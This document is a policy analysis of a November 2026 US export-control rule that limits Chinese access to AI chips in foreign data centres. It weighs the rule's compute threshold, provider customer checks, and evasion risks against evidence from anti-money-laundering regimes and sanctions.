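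The five-country licence requirement in the same rule exempts American buyers if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. BIS announced no such exemption from the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Johor that rents a large cluster to a Chinese laboratory is subject to the same control as its Malaysian competitor.

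The control covers indirect access and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so an operator that rents to a Singaporean middleman still needs a licence if it knows the middleman is acting for a Chinese company. The control applies to running models as well as training them. If Alibaba uses a rented Malaysian data centre to run a chatbot for Indonesian shoppers, that use is covered. But if a Malaysian company downloads one of Alibaba's free models and runs it for its own customers, the control doesn't apply, because Alibaba isn't renting the computing power.

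An operator can't stay under the threshold just by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", which are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count those sites together, and whether to keep machines serving Chinese-headquartered customers separate. Foreign manufacturers can't rely on the de minimis exception, so controlled American chips remain covered inside a foreign-made server, whatever their share of its value.

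The rule also covers changes after delivery. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country counts as a transfer. Chips in Johor can therefore be "transferred" without being moved if their operator starts renting them to a Chinese laboratory. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, then needs the licence, even if they had no role in the original sale.

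BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see on shopping sites and social media, because it considers them less of a security threat.

Regulating chips in this way appears to leave a gap when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. Nobody exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so section 744.24 doesn't seem to apply. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover both cases.

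| | January 2024 proposal | Remote Access Security Act | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Foreigners' accounts with American cloud companies | Remote access to controlled items | Supply of chips to data centres, and changes in their use |
| Chips in the United States | Covered | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Foreign-owned data centre abroad | Only if it resells American cloud services | Covered, if BIS writes a rule | Covered |
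| Main duty | Identify customers and report some training | Whatever BIS later requires | Get a licence above the threshold |

### How much computing power the threshold allows

At the H100's TPP of 15,824, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. With the B300, which scores about 60,000, the operator reaches the threshold at 200 chips, or 25 servers. Dividing the threshold by the bit length gives the speed in 16-bit operations:

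12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second

Large training jobs often run at about 40% of peak speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a customer just below the threshold could perform:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year

This is close to 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The comparison is rough because the first figure limits the size of a cluster, while the EU's threshold applies to the total compute used to train a model.

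The threshold is low compared with the largest training jobs. A job of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on 758 H100s. Biden's 2023 order asked companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, about 130 times the speed at which the new control applies. But a customer below the threshold can still train a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 758 such chips, the same job would take about five months.

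Because the threshold measures capacity, a literal reading means that a company renting 1,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, while one renting 700 for a year does not, although the second does about 255 times as much computing. Operators also need to know whether to count each Chinese customer separately. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describe a threshold for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s at one site, their total is over the limit but no single firm is. A cautious operator will count them together until BIS says otherwise. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the method of counting customers together as subjects for public comment.

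### Spreading the work over several providers

Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 700 H100s from each of five companies in five countries, and the companies' data centres are not connected to each other. Each company supplies about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Together, the laboratory's 3,500 chips have more than four times the threshold TPP. Running at 40% of peak speed for a year, they could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

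The laboratory can use most of that capacity without connecting the sites. It can run a finished model at all five, test different designs at each, or use the model to generate training material for the next one.

Training one model across all five is harder. A 16-bit copy of a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers takes up 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, often every few seconds, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting. The laboratory could instead let each site work alone for several hundred steps before combining the results. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this method, which they called DiLoCo, in 2023. Eight groups of machines communicated 500 times less than usual with no loss of quality, but the models were hundreds of times smaller than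 the one in this example.

If the laboratory connects the sites itself, BIS could argue that they have become linked data centres. But section 744.24 depends on knowledge, and a provider in Brazil may not know that its customer also rents chips in Thailand.

Splitting compute across data centres works much better for one laboratory than for the whole Chinese industry. If BIS counts all Chinese customers at a site together, keeping 670,000 H100-equivalents below the threshold would take nearly 900 unlinked data centres. If it counts each customer separately, ten customers could share each site, and about 90 sites would be enough. How much of the rented compute the rule affects could therefore depend on whether the threshold applies to "an entity" or "companies".

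BIS could catch a customer that splits its orders only if someone added up the rentals centrally. For example, every operator that uses American chips could report the ultimate parent of each large customer and the number of chips that customer rents, perhaps starting at a tenth of the threshold. BIS would then see that five orders of 700 chips came from customers with the same parent. The reports would be short, but foreign operators would have to hand their customer lists to the US government, and many would object.

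### The provider's task

If an operator in Johor receives an order for 600 H100s from a software company registered in Singapore, it first has to identify the customer by checking the company register, the directors, the bank account that will pay, and whether the business plausibly needs 600 chips. It also has to ask whether the customer will use the chips itself. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. The data centre belonged to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. In an arrangement like that, the data centre's owner may know its tenant well without knowing who the tenant is running the chips for.

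The operator then has to find the ultimate parent. A large company may have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, offices in Singapore and its real management in Beijing, so its place of registration isn't enough to establish where it is headquartered. BIS also expects operators to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries, including minority shareholders. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) describes similar difficulties with another BIS rule for companies owned by blacklisted parties. The law firm found no commercial screening tool that could add up ownership shares across several lists, and warned that EU privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might prohibit collecting some of the data.

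Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If a laboratory does this and has no Chinese parent, the headquarters test may no longer apply to it, even if its founders and most of its engineers stay the same.

If the Singapore company turns out to have a Chinese parent, the operator adds its 600 chips to those of other such customers at the site and at any linked site. If there are no other such customers, the 600 H100s total about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the threshold. The operator can accept the order but has to keep monitoring it. The customer may ask for 200 more chips, replace its H100s with B300s, or be bought by a Chinese company halfway through the contract. Any of these changes could require a licence, even if no chips move.

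At that point the operator can refuse the extra business or apply to BIS. To apply, it would have to explain who the customer is and what the customer wants to compute, so the customer may prefer to go elsewhere. Many operators will probably refuse, since a large Chinese customer is worth less to them than their next delivery of Nvidia chips.

### What a provider can see

The idea that data centre operators could keep records, verify developers' claims and enforce rules comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argued that providers can learn a good deal from information they already collect or could easily collect, without reading customers' data.

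| What the provider has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | Which chips, how many and for how long | What the customer does with them |
| Power use and chip activity | Whether the chips run steadily for weeks or follow users' daily habits | What kind of model is involved |
| Traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | The content of the exchange |
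| Traffic to the internet | Roughly where connections come from | Who is behind a relay in another country |
| The customer's code, data and model | Nearly everything | Little, but providers don't normally look |

A provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of a training job from its bills alone. A customer that rents 700 H100s for 90 days can't perform more than about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision, even if the chips run at full speed throughout. The provider can therefore tell a regulator that the customer did not pass 10²⁵ FLOP at the provider's site without knowing anything about the model, though it doesn't know what the customer did at other sites.

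How much a provider can see of a customer's work depends on the service. On a managed platform, the provider's software starts the training job and records its settings. A customer who rents bare machines controls the operating system, so the provider sees little beyond electricity use and network traffic. Some newer chips can also keep data encrypted in memory, which hides it even from the owner of the machine.

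It has also become harder to distinguish training a model from running one. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and developers adjust it according to how good those answers are. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, so from outside the job can look like a model serving customers. Section 744.24 largely avoids this problem by covering both training and running. A rule requiring developers to test a model after a large training job would depend much more on the distinction.

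The recommender exemption, however, brings back the problem of verifying what a cluster is used for. Companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, run enormous recommender systems and also develop language models. Both may run on the same kind of chips, and newer recommender systems share much of their technology with language models. An operator can ask for a signed statement that a cluster only recommends videos, but would need to inspect the software to verify it. Unless BIS tells operators what evidence to ask for, a customer could claim the exemption for thousands of chips and quietly move some of them to other work.

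### Existing services and the argument over the past

Operators that already served Chinese customers on a significant scale must hold the licence by 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period ends. An application alone does not appear to be enough. A disputed application can take longer than the usual 30-day review, so an operator that applied in late December could miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

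BIS also made claims in the rule about whether those earlier arrangements were legal, which Morrison Foerster dispute. Operators have a good case. They could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley concludes that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence. Operators could also cite the guidance of 31 May 2026, which allows "bona fide operators", a term BIS did not define, to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, this allowance extends to data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence.

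The two older opinions were about selling computing power, not how the provider got its machines, which gives the government an answer to them. An operator that hid a Chinese customer's training plans from its chip supplier after BIS's May 2025 warning could therefore have had a lawful rental contract but acquired its chips unlawfully. Operators whose customers only ran models, or who bought their chips before that warning, are in a stronger position.

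If the old deployments were illegal, not only the operators but also a bank that lent against the servers or a technician who repairs them could be at risk under General Prohibition 10, the clause BIS used against Huawei's chips. BIS can put pressure on operators without proving a past offence by threatening to refuse them later licences. That threat is effective against a growing company that needs more chips, but an operator content with the machines it has could let the deadline pass.

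### Cost, privacy and lost business

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for large accounts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer at the threshold pays about $13 million a year, and even a thorough $100,000 investigation of its ownership would add less than 1% to that bill. Checking thousands of small customers this thoroughly would be wasteful, so a provider could limit itself to basic identity checks until an account reaches, say, 75 chips. Providers would still need to monitor small accounts to some extent, because a customer can split its use among ten of them under different names. Small providers will also find the work harder than Amazon or Microsoft will, since those companies already have large compliance departments, so the rule may push some business toward the biggest companies.

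Privacy is a more serious concern. An AI company's code and training data may be its most valuable property, and it has good reason to fear a provider that inspects them, particularly one that builds competing models. Providers can apply the threshold using only bills and ownership records, but any rule that depends on what a customer computes, including the recommender exemption, requires closer inspection. BIS could drop the exemption and license recommender systems individually, which would protect customers' secrets from their providers but require more paperwork from companies that BIS considers harmless. Ownership records can be sensitive too. Where EU or Chinese law prevents a customer from supplying them, the provider may have to turn the customer away even with no evidence of wrongdoing.

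Cloud companies will also lose customers. Some operators in South-East Asia built their data centres around Chinese demand, as Megaspeed did with Alibaba's commitment. Their Chinese customers can't easily find another foreign provider, because the control applies to American chips everywhere and Huawei makes too few chips to replace what they rent. In the short run, the operators and their lenders will therefore bear much of the loss. If Chinese supply grows, rented Huawei chips could become a viable alternative, and American officials would know much less about how they were used.

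Another argument against a strict ban is that renting gives a regulator more control than selling does. A provider can cut off a tenant the day it breaks a promise, whereas a buyer would keep its chips. BIS could therefore license a Chinese laboratory's rental on condition that the laboratory tests its models. That is probably the best offer a regulator seeking compliance can make to a laboratory outside its jurisdiction. Those who want to deny China computing power will reply that the laboratory can download each model as soon as it is trained, after which the provider cannot take it back.

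## What anti-money-laundering checks have achieved

For more than 30 years, banks have had to identify their customers and report suspicious ones, so their record is the best evidence of what similar duties could achieve at companies that rent out computing power. The checks have given investigators a lot of useful information. They have been much worse at stopping customers who use a company to hide their identity, which is probably how a barred Chinese laboratory would try to rent chips.

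### How a bank checks its customers

A bank's know-your-customer procedure usually runs as follows:

1. The bank establishes who the customer is, from a passport or, for a company, its registration papers.
2. It finds the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.
3. It monitors the account for payments that don't fit the customer's business.
4. If it suspects a crime, it sends a suspicious-activity report to a government unit without telling the customer.
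5. If it neglects these duties, its regulator can fine it or restrict its business.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, writes the international standards, which more than 180 countries have agreed to follow. Under its "risk-based approach", a bank should check riskier customers more closely.

American banks report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that fiscal year. They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which the law requires even when nothing looks suspicious.

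### Shopping for an anonymous company

Criminals often try to defeat the second step with a shell company, which has no real business but can open accounts and sign contracts. Many firms set up such companies for customers, and the FATF standards require that someone be able to trace the real owner. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether these firms asked for proof of identity. The researchers posed as 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what documents they would need to provide.

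They assigned the customer profiles at random. The control customer came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway. The "corruption" customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The "terrorism" customer came from a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails mentioned legal penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The table gives results as shares of all emails sent in the international sample, which included only a few American firms.

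| Customer | No reply | Firm wanted certified ID | Firm wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Mentioned penalties | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |

Firms asked the risky customers for certified documents less often than they asked the control customer, the opposite of what should happen if the risk-based approach worked. They ignored more of the risky emails, which gives some protection, but a customer who gets no reply can write to another firm. In this sample, a customer had to approach an average of 12 firms to find one that would set up a company without any identification.

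Across both samples, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found lower compliance in rich countries. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents. The United States did not license or regulate these firms, while firms in several countries that did had near-perfect compliance. This is the most encouraging result for a compute regulator, because it suggests identity checks can work when a government supervises the companies that carry them out.

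#### Ten years later, and at banks

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of about 5,400 emails, sent in 2020 and 2021. The share that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that produced a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. These results are preliminary and come from a different pool of firms, so they are weak evidence that compliance got worse. But they give no sign of improvement after a decade of new laws. Some of those laws created public registers of beneficial owners without requiring anyone to check the entries, and the British register included false ones, such as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

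The same team then tested banks. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), they set up a dozen real companies and sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks asking for corporate accounts (*Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*). The banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) adds that signs of terrorism risk did lead to more refusals and silence, but that banks tended to accept or reject a company outright instead of investigating it. They also showed no more interest in a company with $30 million in annual revenue than in one with $500,000. The researchers think banks mostly follow routines. However, an email is only the first contact, and some banks might have asked harder questions before opening an account.

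Nobody seems to have published a similar test of companies that rent out AI chips. Such a test would be fairly cheap. A regulator could register a few companies with a Chinese parent hidden behind one or two holding companies, ask to rent 800 H100s from each of a few hundred providers, and record which providers found the parent. Repeating the test every year would show whether the checks were improving.

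### What investigators do with the reports

Banks' reports seem to help investigators more with suspects they already have than with finding new ones. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, 11.7% of the criminal investigations opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report from a bank or other business. But FinCEN, which collects these reports, had at least one on file about the main suspect in 88.6% of all the investigations opened that year.

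Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that these figures show the system doesn't work. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) estimates that only about 275 IRS investigations came from the year's 28.7 million reports of all kinds. The comparison is too harsh, because the IRS is one of several hundred agencies that can search the reports, and the FBI doesn't publish how many of its own cases began with one. Anthony also argues that investigators who already have a suspect could get a warrant for the bank's records. This is a good argument against automatic reports but a weaker one against identity checks, since investigators can't use a warrant to get the name of an owner the bank never identified.

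Automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000 have the worst record. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts roughly 167 million of them in fiscal 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The threshold has not changed since 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year.

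A fixed compute threshold could cause a similar problem much sooner. Customers need far fewer new chips than old ones to reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so more ordinary customers will cross it as chips improve. BIS might have good reason to keep the threshold fixed, because the amount of computing it represents stays the same, unlike the value of $10,000. But BIS should make that choice deliberately and review the threshold every year or so.

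In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks by how well they combat illicit finance instead of by technical compliance. Under the proposal, once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for its most serious failures. This could free banks from pointless paperwork, but regulators would need to measure effectiveness, and they have no good way to do that.

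### How much criminal money gets caught

The best-known estimate of results comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Its report *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) put the criminal money available for laundering in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, and estimated that authorities worldwide seized or froze around 0.2% of laundered money. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses over 100 times what authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind Pol's estimate, with about $3 billion recovered out of $3 trillion at a compliance cost of more than $300 billion.

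European estimates are higher. From 2010 to 2014, EU authorities froze 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1%, according to Europol figures cited by Statewatch (2016). Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that in January 2026 the confiscation rate was still below 2% of organised crime's estimated income of at least €139 billion a year. The European and global figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different crimes and kinds of seizure.

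All these estimates depend on a guess at how much criminal money exists. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) calls the recycled global figures "facts by repetition" and finds no evidence that anyone uses them to judge whether a policy works. Pol says his own data are poorly validated. Officials also disagree about the aim of the checks. Ferwerda (2018) heard answers ranging from confiscating criminal assets to complying with the FATF's recommendations.

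More fundamentally, seizure rates don't measure deterrence. If a bank's questions make a fraudster give up, or force a drug gang to pay a launderer more, the seizure rate doesn't change. The low rates show that authorities rarely take criminals' money, not that the checks have no effect. Supporters of the system haven't measured its deterrent effect either. U4 Helpdesk's *The financial returns from anti-corruption and anti-money laundering initiatives* (2024) calls the evidence on costs and benefits inconclusive, although some studies find financial returns from recovered assets.

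A compute regulator starts with better data than anti-money-laundering regulators have, because chipmakers know how many chips they have sold. BIS could measure the share of those chips held by providers that have identified their large customers, and how often test customers get past the checks. It would need to collect these figures now, before the checks become routine.

### Why most alarms are false

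Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, 10 of which are fronts for laboratories that it may not serve. Its check catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 2% of the honest customers:

true alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Although the check is quite accurate, only about 4% of the customers it flags are fronts, because nearly all customers are honest. If the company turned away everyone it flagged, it would lose about 200 honest customers to stop nine fronts.

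A bank with 30 million customers and the same error rate would have about 600,000 false alarms. Two analysts could investigate all 209 of the cloud company's alarms in a year, spending two working days on each.

The company can make a larger share of its alarms correct by checking only large customers. If 300 customers rent enough chips to matter, and all 10 fronts are among them, the same check produces nine true alarms and about six false ones. The fronts can respond by renting less from each provider, so the threshold for checking a customer can't be too high.

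A second check helps only if it uses different evidence. If the first check relies on the company register and the second on a commercial database copied from that register, the same false entry will defeat both. Asking who pays the bills, or meeting the engineers who will use the chips, would be more useful. The 90% success rate also looks high, given how the banks and company-formation firms behaved in the experiments.

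### Fines and limits on growth

Regulators fined financial institutions $36 billion between 2008 and 2019, according to Levi, who notes that both large and small banks still break the rules. HSBC's case shows how slowly a large bank can change. In 2012 it agreed to pay $1.9 billion after Mexican drug traffickers laundered money through it, and it spent the next five years under an independent monitor. In 2021 Britain's financial regulator fined it £64 million for weak transaction monitoring that lasted until 2018.

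The cryptocurrency exchange Binance became the largest in the world while letting many customers trade without proving who they were. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept outside monitors. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, stepped down as chief executive and served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The penalties came after Binance had already gained its customers and market position.

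TD Bank, a Canadian bank with a large American business, left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from 2018 to April 2024, according to the Department of Justice. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with the help of five employees. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion in penalties (Fortune, 2024).

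Regulators also capped the assets of TD's American banks at $434 billion and can order cuts of up to 7% for each year the bank fails to comply, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The cap may hurt TD more than the fine, because the bank had spent two decades expanding in the United States through acquisitions.

BIS's power to refuse a data centre operator more chips works like an asset cap in banking, but it would hurt the operator more. The stock of AI compute grows so fast that an operator with no new chips for a year would lose more than half its market share. BIS could also act after a failed inspection instead of waiting years for a guilty plea.

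### When banks give up on whole countries

Heavy penalties can make banks drop customers they could have kept. A small bank in a poor country usually needs an account with a large foreign bank, called a correspondent, to make international payments. The account may earn the correspondent little, while a single missed launderer could lead to a huge fine, so closing the account is often safer than investigating its users. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Anti-money-laundering rules were only one cause, because banks were also cutting unprofitable business.

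This withdrawal, known as de-risking, also affects money-transfer companies and charities. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company through which many Somalis abroad sent money home. Levi notes that the IMF and the World Bank accept that de-risking is a problem, and that being on an FATF list makes it harder and more expensive for a country's banks to find foreign partners. Customers who lose their accounts may turn to cash or informal dealers, where investigators see much less.

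Compute providers have more reason than banks to keep a customer. A Vietnamese start-up that rents 50 H100s at $2 per chip-hour pays about $876,000 a year, which easily covers a $20,000 check of its ownership. But while chips are scarce, a provider can avoid the check by renting the same machines to a German company. Unclear rules also make companies more likely to withdraw service, as Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter suggests.

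I expect providers to drop small customers in high-risk countries first, along with companies whose owners are hard to trace. BIS could reduce this by listing the documents that are enough to clear a customer and promising not to punish a provider that collected them and was still deceived. Fraudsters would then know which documents to forge, so BIS would have to keep some spot checks unpredictable.

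### How far computing power resembles money

| | Money | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Hundreds of thousands of businesses file reports in the US alone | Much less numerous, with five companies holding most of the world's AI compute |
| Dividing it | Easy | Easy for running models, harder for training one large model |
| Moving it | A transfer can take seconds | The chips stay put, but the finished model can move quickly |
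| Physical trace | Often none | Buildings, cooling and a large power supply |
| Hiding the owner | Shell companies | Shell companies |
| Undoing a mistake | Authorities can sometimes freeze and return it | Nobody can take back completed computation |

The small number of suppliers is the regulator's biggest advantage. Suppose each provider independently misses one front company in ten. A laboratory that tries five providers has a 41% chance of getting past at least one, and trying 50 raises the chance to 99.5%. BIS can realistically inspect every large provider, whereas no financial regulator can closely supervise every business that handles money. This advantage shrinks as small cloud companies enter the market.

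Physical size mainly helps regulators find very large clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. An H100 cluster at the November rule's threshold needs only about one megawatt, so it can go unnoticed in a much larger data centre. Electricity records show how big a site is, but they don't identify its tenants.

A laboratory can hide its identity by renting computing power through a new company as easily as a launderer can by opening an account through one. Existing companies can also change owners, as Megaspeed did twice in 2023. An official register of owners helps only if someone verifies the entries and investigators use it. The United States has a database of beneficial owners, but GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that agencies' searches of it trended downward between June 2024 and March 2026.

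Early checks matter more for compute than for money because a compute provider cannot undo its mistake once a front company has downloaded its model. Authorities can sometimes recover stolen money when fraud victims report the theft quickly. FinCEN says its rapid-response programme received reports of $362.6 million in stolen money in fiscal 2025, and that partners froze half of it.

Banking also offers a way to find customers who split their orders among several providers. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, FinCEN sends banks the names of suspects, and the banks report any matching accounts or transactions. In fiscal 2025 it asked about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses from a network of nearly 14,000 institutions. BIS could likewise send cloud companies the names of suspected fronts. Foreign providers might accept this more readily than handing over their full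 customer lists, since they would only have to report matches. BIS would still need to know the name of the front or its owner, so a laboratory using five new companies with five different nominal owners could escape detection unless the providers had identified the real owner.

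## Blacklists and secondary sanctions

A regulator that catches a foreign company breaking its rules often can't arrest anyone or seize machines. It can still forbid people in its jurisdiction to deal with the company, and threaten foreigners who continue to do so. The US government has three main instruments for this, and the campaign since 2022 to keep electronics out of Russia is the best-documented test of them.

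### Three instruments

The Entity List restricts the supply of goods to the companies on it. BIS added the Chinese AI company Zhipu in January 2025, and the notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets out how the list works. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party is acting against US security or foreign policy interests or may do so. Officials from several departments vote on each case. As in Megaspeed's case, sellers then need a licence to supply the listed company with any item covered by the EAR, and BIS often presumes it will refuse one. The company keeps its bank accounts and can still sell to Americans. The list doesn't stop it from renting computing power, although the November 2026 rule may now do so.

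Under blocking sanctions, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) names a person or company, and Americans must then freeze any of the target's property they hold and stop almost all dealings with it. The same applies to any company at least half owned by blocked parties. Most dollar payments between foreigners pass through banks in the United States, so a blocked company also can't make or receive most dollar payments.

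Secondary sanctions penalize third parties for doing business with a sanctioned target. For example, the US government can threaten to cut off a Turkish bank or a Malaysian trader from the American market if they keep serving the target, even though neither has to obey American law.

| | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | Secondary sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agency | BIS | OFAC | OFAC |
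| What the target loses | American-controlled goods, software and technology | Assets in American hands, dollar payments, dealings with Americans | Banks and suppliers in third countries |
| Who has to act | Sellers anywhere | Americans and American banks | Foreigners with American business to protect |
| Common way round it | Unlisted buyers | Front companies, other currencies | Partners with no American business |

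The Entity List is the obvious choice against a laboratory or data centre that needs more American chips, but it does little to a company that already has its chips or makes its own. Blocking sanctions would hurt such a company more if it has customers or lenders abroad, but they would also hurt bystanders. If OFAC blocked a large cloud operator in Johor, for example, its American customers would have to leave along with the Chinese laboratory that prompted the sanctions. To impose blocking sanctions, a president would also need a declared national emergency that covers the conduct.

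### Why a foreign bank obeys

Suppose a bank in Istanbul handles payments for a trader who sends electronics to Russia.

1. The bank keeps a dollar account with a correspondent bank in New York and uses it to make dollar payments for all its customers.
2. OFAC finds that the Istanbul bank has handled a significant payment for Russia's arms industry. It tells American banks to close or restrict the account.
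3. The New York bank complies, because it is in the United States and would face heavy penalties if it refused. No Turkish court or official has to agree.
4. The Istanbul bank can no longer make normal dollar payments for any customer, including those with no connection to Russia. Its other foreign partners may drop it too.

The threat alone is usually enough. If the bank earns $2 million a year from Russian trade and $200 million from business that depends on dollars, it should refuse the Russian trade once it thinks the yearly risk of losing its account is above:

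2 ÷ 200 = 1%

In Executive Order 14114 of 22 December 2023, President Biden threatened secondary sanctions against foreign banks that deal with Russia's military suppliers "knowingly or unknowingly" (Akin Gump, *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions*, 2024). A bank therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions, and many will find it safest to refuse anything connected with Russia. The deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, said that chief executives of large banks soon asked for meetings to find out how to keep their access to the dollar, and that their Russian business "pales in comparison" to their dollar business (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*).

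The threat of secondary sanctions doesn't work on a bank with little dollar business to lose. The Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks, and Kunlun went on to handle much of China's trade with Iran. Other banks may be too important to cut off. According to the Deccan Herald, sanctions on major Chinese banks would leave many American companies unable to pay Chinese factories, which could freeze supply chains and raise prices in the United States. The threat is most credible against medium-sized banks in third countries, which need dollars but aren't essential to the American economy.

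### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern" and accused it of handling illicit money for North Korea. The Treasury proposed a rule barring American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia. Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Banks elsewhere then dropped North Korean customers, so the damage to the country was much greater than $25 million. All this happened before the rule took effect in 2007.

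The political results were worse. North Korea boycotted talks on its nuclear programme and, in October 2006, tested its first nuclear weapon. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its reactor at Yongbyon, and the United States agreed to resolve the dispute over the money. North Korea shut the reactor that July but tested another weapon in 2009. The financial pressure probably helped bring about the 2007 deal, but it may also have helped wreck the earlier talks.

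Returning the $25 million took months because commercial banks were afraid to handle it. The money eventually went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank. A regulator that promises a laboratory relief in return for testing its models could face the same problem, since banks and chip sellers may stay away long after the government lets them return.

### How much electronics reached Russia

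The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan keep a shared list of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs most, from processors to machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers at the KSE Institute in Kyiv add up what other countries report selling to it. Their totals exclude exports from the United Arab Emirates, which doesn't publish the necessary data, and undercount goods that exporters hide.

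Russia's imports of these goods fell to well under half of their pre-invasion level immediately after the controls began, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). Chinese sales began to make up some of the loss by late 2022. The tracker's July edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) puts China's share at 75–85%, up from 25–30% before the war. Total imports never returned to their old level, even though Russia was expanding its arms production and needed more of everything on the list.

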